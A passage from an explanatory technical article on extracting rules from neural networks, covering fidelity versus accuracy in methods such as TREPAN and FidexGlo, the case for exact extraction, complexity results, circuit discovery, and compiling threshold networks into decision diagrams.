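| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 89.3% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 96.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks and more accurate than ID2-of-3+'s on all but word stress, an exception Craven attributes mainly to the limit on tree size. On protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults, they were significantly more accurate than both.

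These results don't show that extraction is generally better than learning from the data. Craven deliberately chose tasks on which networks were more accurate than ordinary trees, since otherwise there would be little reason to train a network first. TREPAN's trees were not always simpler than C4.5's. For protein coding they had an average of 9 tests, compared with 153 for C4.5, but for promoters they had 12, compared with 7, and those 12 tests referred to features 106 times, compared with 7 times for C4.5.

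Craven reports fidelity only for TREPAN, but the first inequality gives an upper limit on fidelity for the other programs. On heart disease, C4.5's accuracy was 9.9 points below the network's, so its trees agreed with the network on at most 90.1% of test patients, compared with 96.0% for TREPAN's. On protein coding, the limit for C4.5 is 96.3%, so we can't tell from the accuracies which program's trees were more faithful.

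Four of the tasks have two classes, so the equation for d applies to them. It gives the following approximate figures.

| Task | Fidelity where the network is right | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 96% | 58% |
| Heart disease | 97% | 91% |
| Promoters | 92% | 59% |
| Voting | 98% | 85% |

The protein-coding and heart-disease trees have similar overall fidelity (94.1% and 96.0%), but the heart-disease trees repeat nine-tenths of the network's mistakes, while the protein-coding trees repeat fewer than six-tenths. This difference barely affects overall fidelity because the network's mistakes are a small part of the test set.

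The promoter task also gives a small example of Zhou's dilemma. Between the first study and the thesis, which used a revised algorithm and allowed larger trees, TREPAN's fidelity on promoters rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, but its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 87.4%. The network's accuracy was 90.6% in both. By the same equation, the newer trees matched the network's correct answers on an additional 1.6% of all examples and its mistakes on an additional 1.8%, so the effects on accuracy almost cancelled out. The drop in accuracy is about one example out of 468 and could easily be chance, but the rise in fidelity brought no gain in accuracy. On the other three tasks that the studies share, both measures rose.

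### FidexGlo

FidexGlo, a recent method, also measures the accuracy of its rules on the test inputs where they agree with the model. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to networks whose first layer rounds each input to one of a limited number of values. The network's answer can then change only at known thresholds, which the rules use as their conditions.

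Fidex builds a rule for a single training example by repeatedly adding the threshold condition that most increases fidelity on the training data, until the rule reaches 100% fidelity or a maximum number of conditions. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training example, ranks the resulting rules by how many examples they cover, and keeps rules from the top of the list until they cover the whole training set.

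The table gives average results on test data. The breast cancer models and the ionosphere models, which classify radar signals, are ensembles of 25 small networks. The other three models are image networks.

| Task | Model accuracy | Fidelity | Rule accuracy | Rule accuracy where both agree | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.0% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 14 |
| Ionosphere | 92.8% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 21 |
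| Handwritten digits | 99.43% | 96.43% | 96.09% | 99.58% | 6,082 |
| Happy faces | 90.81% | 93.06% | 86.21% | 91.38% | 6,765 |
| Cracks in buildings | 99.86% | 99.30% | 99.21% | 99.88% | 1,104 |

In every row, the model is more accurate on the cases where the rules agree with it than it is overall. This happens whenever the rules match the model's correct answers more often than its mistakes, as TREPAN's trees also did. Agreement is therefore some evidence that an answer is correct, though accuracy here is at most 1.5 points higher when they agree.

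When the rules and the network disagree, which one is usually right depends on the dataset. On the faces, they disagree on 6.94% of images, and the rules are 4.60 points less accurate. This implies that only the network is right on 5.77% of all images and only the rules are right on 1.17%, so the network is right in about five out of six disagreements. On the ionosphere data, the rules are right in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements, which is why they are more accurate than the ensemble. But there are only 351 examples, so their one-point advantage amounts to three or four signals.

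In the face task, about a quarter of the test images show happy faces, so a rule that always answers "unhappy" would be 75.3% accurate. The 6,765 rules beat that baseline by 11 points, and the network beats it by 15.5.

FidexGlo's fidelity figures have a weakness similar to that of AXSGC. The rules are unordered, and an input can satisfy rules for different classes. When this happens, Bologna and colleagues keep only the rules for the class that the model predicts, so the rules agree with the model automatically. Someone with only the rules could not resolve these conflicts. Some test inputs also satisfy no rule, and for these they suggest running Fidex again to produce a new one. The rule set therefore could not replace the model without further work.

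### Why extracted rules sometimes beat their network

Rules are more accurate than their network when they correct more mistakes than they introduce, that is, when c is larger than b. This would be unlikely if disagreements were spread at random. If a network had 90% accuracy and its rules had 95% fidelity, nine out of ten random disagreements would fall on the network's correct answers, and the rules would be 86% accurate.

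Overfitting is the usual explanation for why extracted rules can be more accurate than the network. A network with many weights can learn accidental patterns in its training data, which cause mistakes on new inputs. A short rule is too simple to include these patterns, so it can avoid some of the network's mistakes.

Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tested extracted rules on 1,000 examples from a splice-junction task. Splice junctions are the points where cells cut out unneeded stretches of a gene's sequence while making a protein. The rules were less accurate than the networks on the training data but slightly more accurate on the test data.

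Towell and Shavlik later offered three pieces of evidence that overfitting was responsible. The best comes from the promoter task, where the rules had also originally beaten the networks. When the researchers changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks became more accurate, the rules stayed about the same, and the advantage disappeared. Second, the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for the rules than for the networks. Third, rule extraction can be seen as an extreme form of pruning, in which researchers delete parts of a network and often find that it does better on new data.

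The rules from their MofN method reproduced the network's correct answers much more often than its mistakes. On the splice-junction training examples, the rules matched 95% of the correct answers but only 31% of the mistakes. On promoters, the figures were 98% and 10%.

However, MofN retrains the biases on correctly labeled examples, so some of the corrected mistakes may come from this second round of training. TREPAN, by contrast, learns only from the network's labels, so it can correct a mistake only by failing to copy it. Its trees corrected some mistakes but introduced more, and they were less accurate than the networks on all six of Craven's tasks.

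### How separate the two goals are

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, defends Zhou's division and sees no coherent position between the two goals. He focuses mainly on agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as driving a car. Agents usually have no list of correct actions to be checked against, so task performance replaces accuracy. In one of his examples, researchers trained decision trees to imitate driving programs. The largest trees matched the programs on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

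This result is possible because the first inequality does not carry over to a series of actions. A single different action can put the car in a situation the original program would never have reached, and for which the tree may have learned nothing useful. Someone who wants a tree that drives well should therefore measure how well it drives, which supports Zhou's advice to ignore fidelity when the goal is performance.

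For single predictions the advice is too strong, because one can measure fidelity without correct labels. Suppose a hospital has enough labelled records to establish that a network is 90% accurate, and many more unlabelled records from the same population. If extracted rules agree with the network on 98% of the unlabelled records, the first inequality implies that the rules are at least 88% accurate, apart from sampling error. Fidelity can also be a good target while building the rules. TREPAN optimizes only for fidelity, yet its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task. But when enough labels are available to compare two finished rule sets directly, Zhou is right that the more accurate one is the better classifier, whatever its fidelity.

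Dropping accuracy is harder to defend when the goal is to understand the network. Zhou is right that high accuracy is no merit in rules meant to explain a network, but the correct answers are still needed to find out what the rules have captured. If a network is 96% accurate and a rule set is always right, the rules have 96% fidelity, the same as TREPAN's on heart disease, but they contain none of the network's mistakes. An engineer looking for faults in the network would learn nothing from them. TREPAN's heart-disease trees repeat about 91% of their networks' mistakes. Only labelled examples can distinguish these two cases, so a study that aims to explain a network should report fidelity separately for the network's right and wrong answers.

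## The case for exact agreement and the objections to it

The main reason to demand perfect fidelity is that people who inspect a network often have questions about all of its possible inputs. A regulator may want to know whether a lender's network ever approves someone with no income or savings, or whether an applicant's sex can ever change the decision. A rule set that agrees with the network on 98% of applicants cannot settle either question, because the answer may depend on the other 2%.

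### The transfer argument

The argument starts from three premises:

1. An approximate surrogate gives a different answer from the network on at least one input.
2. The user does not know which inputs these are. A fidelity of 98% gives their share but not their location.
3. A single such input can make a general statement true of the surrogate and false of the network.

It follows that nobody can prove a general statement about a network just by proving it about an approximate surrogate.

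The loan neuron, which computes 2-of-{income, savings, no earlier default}, shows how this goes wrong. Someone who reads the surrogate "(income or savings) and no earlier default" would conclude that nobody with an earlier default gets a loan, but the neuron approves defaulters who have both income and savings. The surrogate "income or savings" implies that earlier defaults never matter, which is also false. Both surrogates imply that an applicant with neither income nor savings never gets a loan. This is true of the neuron, but a reader can't tell from the surrogates which of these conclusions are true.

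If the rules and the network agree on every input in a domain, they are the same function there, so any statement about which inputs lead to which outputs is true of both or of neither. If a user proves from the rules that a certain kind of applicant never gets a loan, or that a certain input never affects the decision, the same is true of the network.

The argument applies to some conclusions more than others. If approximate rules imply that a particular applicant would get a different decision with a different sex recorded, running the network once with each sex will show whether that is true. The second premise matters for claims that cover too many inputs to run.

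Approximate rules can also support claims about averages. If the fidelity is f, the share of applicants that the network approves differs from the share that the rules approve by at most 1 − f. But this guarantee weakens quickly for small groups. Suppose a group makes up a share g of all applicants, and the rules refuse nobody in it. All the disagreements could fall inside the group, so the network might refuse up to (1 − f)/g of its members. At 99% fidelity, the network could refuse up to 5% of a group that makes up a fifth of applicants, and everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

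The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes faithful surrogates from empirical ones by whether their agreement with the network is guaranteed, not by their measured score. An empirical surrogate, such as one of TREPAN's trees, may happen to match the network on every input, but the user cannot rely on this until someone proves it.

The survey's main example of a faithful surrogate is born-again trees, a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a random forest, rather than a neural network, into a single decision tree. The tree gives the same output as the forest on every input and is as small as possible.

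### Questions that are easier to answer on a diagram

Transfer is useful only if the rules are easier to reason about than the network. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tested this by comparing how hard it is to answer the same questions about decision diagrams, single threshold neurons, and networks whose hidden units are ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. All of the models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The decision diagrams are more general than OBDDs because different paths may test the variables in different orders, as long as no path tests a variable twice.

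The table gives their results, with the questions put in terms of loans. "Polynomial" means that some algorithm answers the question in polynomial time.

| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change this applicant's decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these facts about the applicant guarantee the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
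| Are there k facts about the applicant that guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many applicants with these facts does the model approve? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The table contains two new classes. Solving a problem in Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p") means deciding whether something exists that passes a test in every case, such as a set of k facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Most researchers believe the hardest of these problems are harder than anything in NP. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true.

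The diagram for the loan neuron shows why counting is easy on diagrams. Node 1 tests income, nodes 2 and 3 test savings, and node 4 tests for an earlier default. To count the kinds of defaulter the neuron approves, we start at the bottom and write down, for each node, the share of defaulters passing through it who end at output 1.

- Node 4 sends every defaulter to output 0, so its share is 0.
- Node 2 leads to output 0 or to node 4, so its share is also 0.
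- Node 3 leads to node 4 without savings and to output 1 with savings, so its share is 1/2.
- Node 1 leads to nodes 2 and 3, so its share is the average of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4.

The neuron therefore approves one of the four kinds of defaulter. The calculation visits each node once, so its running time depends on the size of the diagram, not on the number of possible applicants. A similar pass finds the smallest change that would reverse a decision. At each node, it records how many of the applicant's facts would have to change to reach the opposite output. For a defaulter with income and no savings, the result at node 1 is one change, either gaining savings or having no default on record.

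A shortcut for counting the applicants a network approves is unlikely to exist for networks in general. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU networks can simulate any logical formula, so this counting is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true. Using only shallow networks doesn't help, because all of the paper's hardness results hold even for a small, fixed number of layers.

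Some questions remain hard even with a diagram, though. Finding out whether k of an applicant's facts are enough to guarantee a decision is NP-complete even on ordinary decision trees. It is easy on a single neuron, where one can rank the facts by how strongly they push the weighted sum towards the decision and check whether the top k are enough. For a single neuron, it therefore makes sense to answer this question from the weights and use a diagram for counting.

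More seriously, the table measures time relative to the size of each model, so a calculation that visits every node once is no help if the diagram has exponentially more nodes than the network has weights. Barceló and colleagues also stress that their results concern the worst case and questions about individual decisions, and do not define what people find interpretable.

A solver can sometimes answer such questions directly on the network. For one question, that may take less computation than extracting exact rules first. Extracting the rules is worthwhile when there are many questions, because the hard computation happens only once.

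### Errors, size and impossible inputs

One objection to exact rules is that they copy the network's errors. This is a drawback if the rules are meant to replace the network as a classifier, but not if they are meant to show what the network does, which Zhou called rule extraction *for* neural networks. Exact rules can also be a good starting point for a better classifier. If the lender decides that defaulters with income and no savings should get loans, and adds a rule approving them, the lender knows that the new rules disagree with the neuron only on those applicants. Approximate rules may also correct some of the network's errors, but the user cannot tell from the rules where they have done so.

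Exact rules may also be too large to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites psychological research suggesting people can handle at most about seven items at once, give or take two. FidexGlo needed 6,765 rules to imitate a network that recognizes happy faces, and even those were not exact. The usual reply is that a program can query a diagram too large for anyone to read, as in the counting example. This works well for a regulator with a list of questions, but less well for an engineer who doesn't yet know what to ask, because a strange rule that would stand out in a list of ten can stay hidden in a diagram with a million nodes. But a short approximate list may leave that rule out altogether.

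A third objection is that exact rules must cover inputs that never occur. They must match the network's answer for a pregnant patient recorded as male, and such cases can make the rules longer without making them more useful to a hospital. The remedy is to require exactness only on a smaller domain. According to the survey, users of born-again trees can restrict the method to regions that contain data. The survey also describes recent methods that shrink a tree ensemble without changing its answers on plausible inputs. One, by Yajima and Matsui, scores every input for plausibility and sets the cut-off so that a chosen fraction of the data lies inside the region where the answers are guaranteed to match. Another, by Akkerman and colleagues, also excludes inputs on which the original ensemble had low confidence.

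The transfer argument still works on a smaller domain, but only for conclusions about inputs inside it. If the domain covers 95% of real cases, about one in twenty falls outside the guarantee. These are the unusual cases, which an auditor may care about most. Even logically impossible inputs can reach a model through typing errors. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. It needs more than 130 pieces of information per person, so if 1% of entries contain an error, more than half of all questionnaires contain at least one.

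A smaller domain also weakens conclusions about which inputs matter. In the town where income and savings always go together, the rule "income" has perfect fidelity to the loan neuron, but it would be wrong to conclude that savings never affect the decision. To support a claim that an input is never used, the domain must include cases that differ only in that input.

### Would exact rules make the network unnecessary?

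Rudin makes a more radical objection: "Explanations must be wrong." She argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. The original would then have been interpretable all along, so any explanation of a true black box must differ from it somewhere.

This argument treats two models that compute the same function as the same model. The loan neuron's inequality and the rule 2-of-{income, savings, no earlier default} give the same answer in all eight cases, but only the rule makes it obvious that the three conditions are interchangeable. Born-again trees are a larger counterexample, since reading a forest of many trees is very different from reading a single equivalent tree. Rudin could reply that such a forest was interpretable from the start. But then nobody can tell whether a model is interpretable without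 looking for exact rules, which is a reason to attempt exact extraction.

Two parts of the argument still hold. First, if exact rules are short enough to read, there is usually little reason to keep using the network, because the rules give the same answers and people can check them. This is an advantage of exact extraction rather than an objection to it. Second, if a function has no exact description short enough to read, every readable rule set disagrees with the network somewhere, so Rudin's claim is true of readable explanations of such functions.

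Rudin also argues that an explanation with 90% agreement is wrong a tenth of the time, so users can trust neither it nor the model it explains. This argument is fair for claims that something never happens, but too strong for claims about averages, which remain accurate to within 10 percentage points.

Rudin advises training a readable model in the first place, which avoids the problem. For example, a program called CORELS learned a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin reports that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. This is good advice for a lender that has not yet chosen a model, whenever the simple and complex models are close in accuracy, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to assess a network already in use.

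### Behaviour and mechanism

COMPAS also illustrates the danger that a surrogate can imitate a model's answers while using different features. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two features could produce the same pattern.

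Perfect fidelity would settle this particular dispute if the domain allows race to vary while everything else stays fixed, because exact rules would show whether changing a person's race alone ever changes the prediction. The rules would describe the network's behaviour, meaning which inputs lead to which outputs, but not the internal steps that produce it.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate the difference in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network combines the components' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

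| Component | Computes |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network always outputs x₂. The exact rule is "output 1 if x₂ is 1". But v₁ alone also produces this output, and so does v₂ XOR v₄, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂.

A network consisting of v₁ and a separate network consisting of v₂ and v₄ have the same exact rule, which doesn't contain x₁. The rule implies that x₁ never affects either network's output, which is true, but the second network uses x₁ in its calculation before cancelling it out. If an engineer disables v₂, the second network outputs x₁ XOR x₂. The first network has no such component, so it can't fail in this way. An exact rule gives a network's output for every input in the domain, but it doesn't predict what happens when someone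 edits, compresses or retrains the network.

To learn how a network works, researchers have to intervene inside it. Biloš and colleagues did this in their May 2026 study of tabular foundation models, which required a surrogate to pass both tests of agreement and an experiment on the network's components.

For TabPFNv2, the surrogate was a vote among the table's labelled rows, weighted by the network's own attention weights. When the researchers replaced these with equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always predicting the most common class. The best surrogate for TabICLv2, another of the networks, averages the network's internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row. Applying each network's surrogate to the other's internal representations lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 percentage points, although the two networks'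 own accuracies differ by only one point.

These experiments show that networks with similar accuracy can depend on different internal processes. But equally accurate networks can disagree on many inputs, so the experiments do not compare two networks with the same function. The evidence about mechanism is also incomplete. Making the attention weights equal shows that TabPFNv2 depends on them, but not that the vote is all it does. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that later processing may contribute when there are many classes. They write that their surrogates "are not claims about internal computation" and present these surrogates as simple descriptions that reproduce what the networks do.

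Even so, the descriptions helped them find weaknesses. TabICLv2's surrogate depends on distances, so they expected the network to lose accuracy if each value in a table was replaced by its rank within its column, which keeps the order but destroys the distances. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points, but by only 0.4 for Mitra, a third network, which converts values to a rank-like scale anyway. An exact surrogate that covered such altered tables would have predicted the same drops, because altering a table only changes the input. But knowing something about the mechanism helped them choose which of the countless possible alterations to try.

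### The cost of asking for mechanism

If exact rules take a lot of computation to extract and still don't explain the network's mechanism, one alternative is to study the mechanism directly. A common approach is circuit discovery, which searches for a small part of the network (a circuit) that reproduces some behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard this search is in feedforward networks.

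Even in the easiest version, where the circuit only has to match the network's output on a single given input, deciding whether there is such a circuit with at most a given number of neurons is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It combines a search through possible circuits with a check over all inputs, as does the search for a small exact rule set. Asking for a mechanism therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of guaranteeing agreement on every input.

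Accepting a slightly larger circuit does not remove the difficulty. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, as well as efficient algorithms that can get within any percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. Because the single-input version is in NP, a program can translate it into a satisfiability problem and pass it to a SAT solver. Adolfi and colleagues note that this is not possible for the version that covers all inputs.

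They did find that a much weaker task is easy, namely finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit matches the network on the given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks the match, but any number of its other neurons may be useless. The algorithm puts the neurons in some order and considers removing them one by one. The full network matches itself, and we assume the empty one does not, so at some step removing one more neuron must turn a match into a mismatch. To find such a step, the algorithm tests the halfway point, keeps the half that begins with a match and ends with a mismatch, and repeats. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests.

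Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain why popular methods for finding circuits give mixed results. These methods typically remove one component after another as long as the behaviour hardly changes. They run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The circuits they find can look faithful on the test examples and still fail on other inputs, as approximate rules can.

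Hadad and colleagues measured how often this happens and what it takes to prevent it. They looked for circuits in image networks in two ways. The first, which needed less computation, checked on sampled images that the circuit's scores stayed within a set tolerance of the network's. The second used a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, to establish this for every point in a small region around the given images. For this, they joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, and the verifier bounded the difference between the two outputs.

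| Images | Time with sampling | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the circuits found with the verifier hold throughout their regions by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for the handwritten digits. But finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, and the guarantee is still weaker than perfect fidelity because it allows a small difference between the scores and covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen images.

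## How exact extraction is done

Running a network on every input guarantees exact rules, but is feasible only when there are few inputs. Exact methods therefore use the weights to find large groups of inputs that the network treats alike, and handle each group in one step. Threshold neurons and ReLUs need different methods because a threshold neuron has only two possible outputs, while a ReLU can output any non-negative number.

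### From a threshold neuron to a decision diagram

Shi and colleagues' method applies to networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose units are all threshold neurons. It turns each neuron into an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), connects the diagrams in the same way as the neurons, and compiles the result into a single diagram for the whole network.

The loan neuron in its simplest form, A + B − C ≥ 1, shows how the first step works. The program tests the inputs in a fixed order and keeps track of the sum so far. After A and B there are four cases:

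| A | B | Sum so far | What remains to check | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −C ≥ 1 | always 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −C ≥ 0 | 1 if C is 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −C ≥ 0 | 1 if C is 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −C ≥ −1 | always 1 |

The two middle cases have the same sum, so they give the same output as each other for each value of C, and the program merges them into one node that tests C. The other two cases don't need a test of C. This leaves one test of A, two of B and one of C, which is the four-node OBDD we already used for this neuron.

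With the original weights (1.15, 0.95 and −1.05) and a threshold of 0.52, the middle sums are 0.95 and 1.15. The two cases still behave alike, because any sum from 0.52 up to just under 1.57 reaches the threshold if C is 0 and falls below it if C is 1. Looking for equal sums is therefore not enough to find all the cases that can be merged. For exact compilation, Shi and colleagues use an algorithm by Chan and Darwiche that also merges cases like these.

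Merging keeps the OBDD of a neuron with n inputs to O(2^(n/2)) nodes, meaning at most a constant times 2^(n/2). After i tests there are at most 2^i different sums so far, which limits the upper half of the diagram. The n − i untested inputs can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts, so the sums so far fall into at most 2^(n−i) + 1 groups that behave differently, which limits the lower half. The two limits are about equal when i = n/2, where each is about 2^(n/2). For 20 inputs this is about a thousand, compared with a million rows in the truth table. For 256 inputs it is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, although the algorithm often does much better than the bound.

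The bound is much smaller for neurons with small integer weights. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and the threshold. Every running sum is a whole number between −W and W, so each level of the diagram has at most 2W + 1 nodes. The whole diagram has O(nW) nodes, and a program can build it in O(nW) time by filling in a table with a row for each input and a column for each possible sum. For A + B − C ≥ 1, n is 3 and W is 4.

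This algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time. Its running time is polynomial in W, but each extra digit in the weights makes W about ten times larger. Compiling a neuron is NP-hard, so an algorithm polynomial in the number of digits would prove that P = NP.

To use the table on weights with decimals, Shi and colleagues multiply them by a constant and drop any remaining decimals. Multiplying the loan neuron by 10 gives 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which is the same function. Dropping the decimals without multiplying first gives A − C ≥ 0, which approves an applicant with no income, no savings and no earlier default. The OBDD is exact for the truncated neuron but may not be for the original.

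Shi and colleagues tested truncation on ten single neurons, each with 256 inputs and trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits the program ran out of memory for every neuron. Truncation is therefore a good way to get an accurate classifier with a manageable diagram, but it gives an auditor no guarantee about the original neuron.

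It is also possible to extract readable rules from a neuron directly. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, first remove negative weights by replacing inputs with their negations. The loan neuron becomes

1.15A + 1.05(¬C) + 0.95B ≥ 1.57.

The two smallest weights add up to 2.00, which is above the threshold, so any two conditions are enough to activate the neuron. The largest weight alone is below the threshold, so one condition is never enough. This proves the neuron computes 2-of-{A, B, ¬C}. A similar check finds rules in which each input either determines the output or leaves it to depend on the next input.

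If neither check succeeds, the algorithm splits the problem on the input with the largest weight and runs again on each half. This always gives an exact formula, but the formula can be exponentially long, and longer than necessary. For example, a neuron with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 outputs 1 exactly when at least three of its first six inputs are 1. The algorithm does not find this rule because of the irrelevant seventh input, and instead produces a nested formula several lines long. Liu and colleagues also warn that substituting one layer's formulas into the next layer's can make the result very complicated.

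### From many diagrams to one

Connecting the OBDDs is easy. A node that tests X becomes the circuit "(X and the diagram for X = 1) or (not X and the diagram for X = 0)". In later layers, X is the output of an earlier neuron rather than a network input. The resulting circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates gives the same output as the network on every input.

The circuit is exact but hard to query, because neurons that share inputs can't vary independently. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, the loan neuron h₁ and a neuron h₂ that outputs 1 if A or B is 1. The output neuron outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1, which requires h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Its OBDD, taken alone, has a path to 1 for that combination. But any two of the three loan conditions include A or B, so h₁ = 1 forces h₂ = 1, and the network always outputs 0. Finding such impossible combinations in a large circuit is a satisfiability problem.

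To solve it once for all later queries, Shi and colleagues compile the circuit into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). An OBDD node branches on the value of one variable, whereas an SDD node can branch on a statement about several variables. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) gives a recursive definition. It begins with a variable tree, a binary tree with the variables at its leaves, which repeatedly divides the variables into a left group and a right group. The simplest SDDs are "true", "false", a single variable and a negated variable. Every other SDD is a list of pairs

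(p₁, s₁), (p₂, s₂), …, (pₖ, sₖ),

where each p is an SDD over variables in the left group and each s is an SDD over variables in the right group. Exactly one p is true for any values of the left variables, and the s paired with it gives the output.

With A and B on the left and C on the right, the loan neuron has three pairs:

- if A and B, then true
- if neither A nor B, then false
- if exactly one of A and B, then ¬C.

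An OBDD is the special case in which the left group always contains a single variable. Some functions have small SDDs but only exponentially large OBDDs.

SDDs suit this task because they are easy to combine. To negate one, the program negates every s. To join two SDDs with "and", it pairs each p in one with each p in the other, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and joins the corresponding s parts. For h₁ and ¬h₂ in the example above, this gives:

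| Left variables | h₁ | ¬h₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | true | false | false |
| neither A nor B | false | true | false |
| exactly one of A and B | ¬C | false | false |

All three results are false, so the program replaces the whole diagram with the constant "false", which proves that the network never outputs 1.

The full compilation starts with an SDD for each input and combines these gate by gate until it reaches the network's output. Joining two SDDs with s and t nodes takes time proportional to s × t. But the diagrams can grow at every step, so a long series of joins can take exponential time.

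This compilation step is still a bottleneck. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), the program d4 can compile logical formulas that no SDD compiler can handle, such as the rules of a 6×6 Sudoku, but it fails on the standard 9×9 puzzle. d4 does this by giving up the fixed variable tree, which makes the diagrams harder to combine.

### The digit study

Shi and colleagues tried the whole procedure on 16×16-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Their networks apply a 3×3 filter across the image to produce a 7×7 grid of neurons, then a 2×2 filter across that grid to produce a 3×3 grid. A final neuron combines these nine outputs. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so compiling each one exactly was easy, even though the whole network has 256 inputs.

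The researchers converted a network that distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy into an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The diagram covers all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible images, so they could use it to prove general statements about the network. For example, in one image of a 0, they found three white pixels that guarantee the answer "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. They then filled in the other pixels to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. They also found a block of pixels near the middle of the image that never affects the output.

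Next they trained two networks with the same structure to distinguish 1s from 2s. The robustness of an image is the smallest number of pixels that must change to change the network's answer. To average robustness over all images, the program first builds a diagram of the images that the network puts in one class. It then builds a diagram of those that stay in that class after any one pixel changes, then after any two, and so on. It counts the images in each diagram and repeats the procedure for the other class.

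| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

The networks have similar accuracy, but the first is more than three times as robust on average over all 2²⁵⁶ images. Almost all of these images look like random noise, though, and on real digits the difference is much smaller. In *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) consider the average over all images of little practical use and measure robustness on sampled images instead.

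The SDDs have perfect fidelity to networks of threshold neurons, but Shi and colleagues trained their networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1. They replaced these with threshold neurons after training. When Tang and colleagues did the same with a similar network, its accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22%. An auditor could therefore rely on the SDD only if the bank or hospital uses the converted network.

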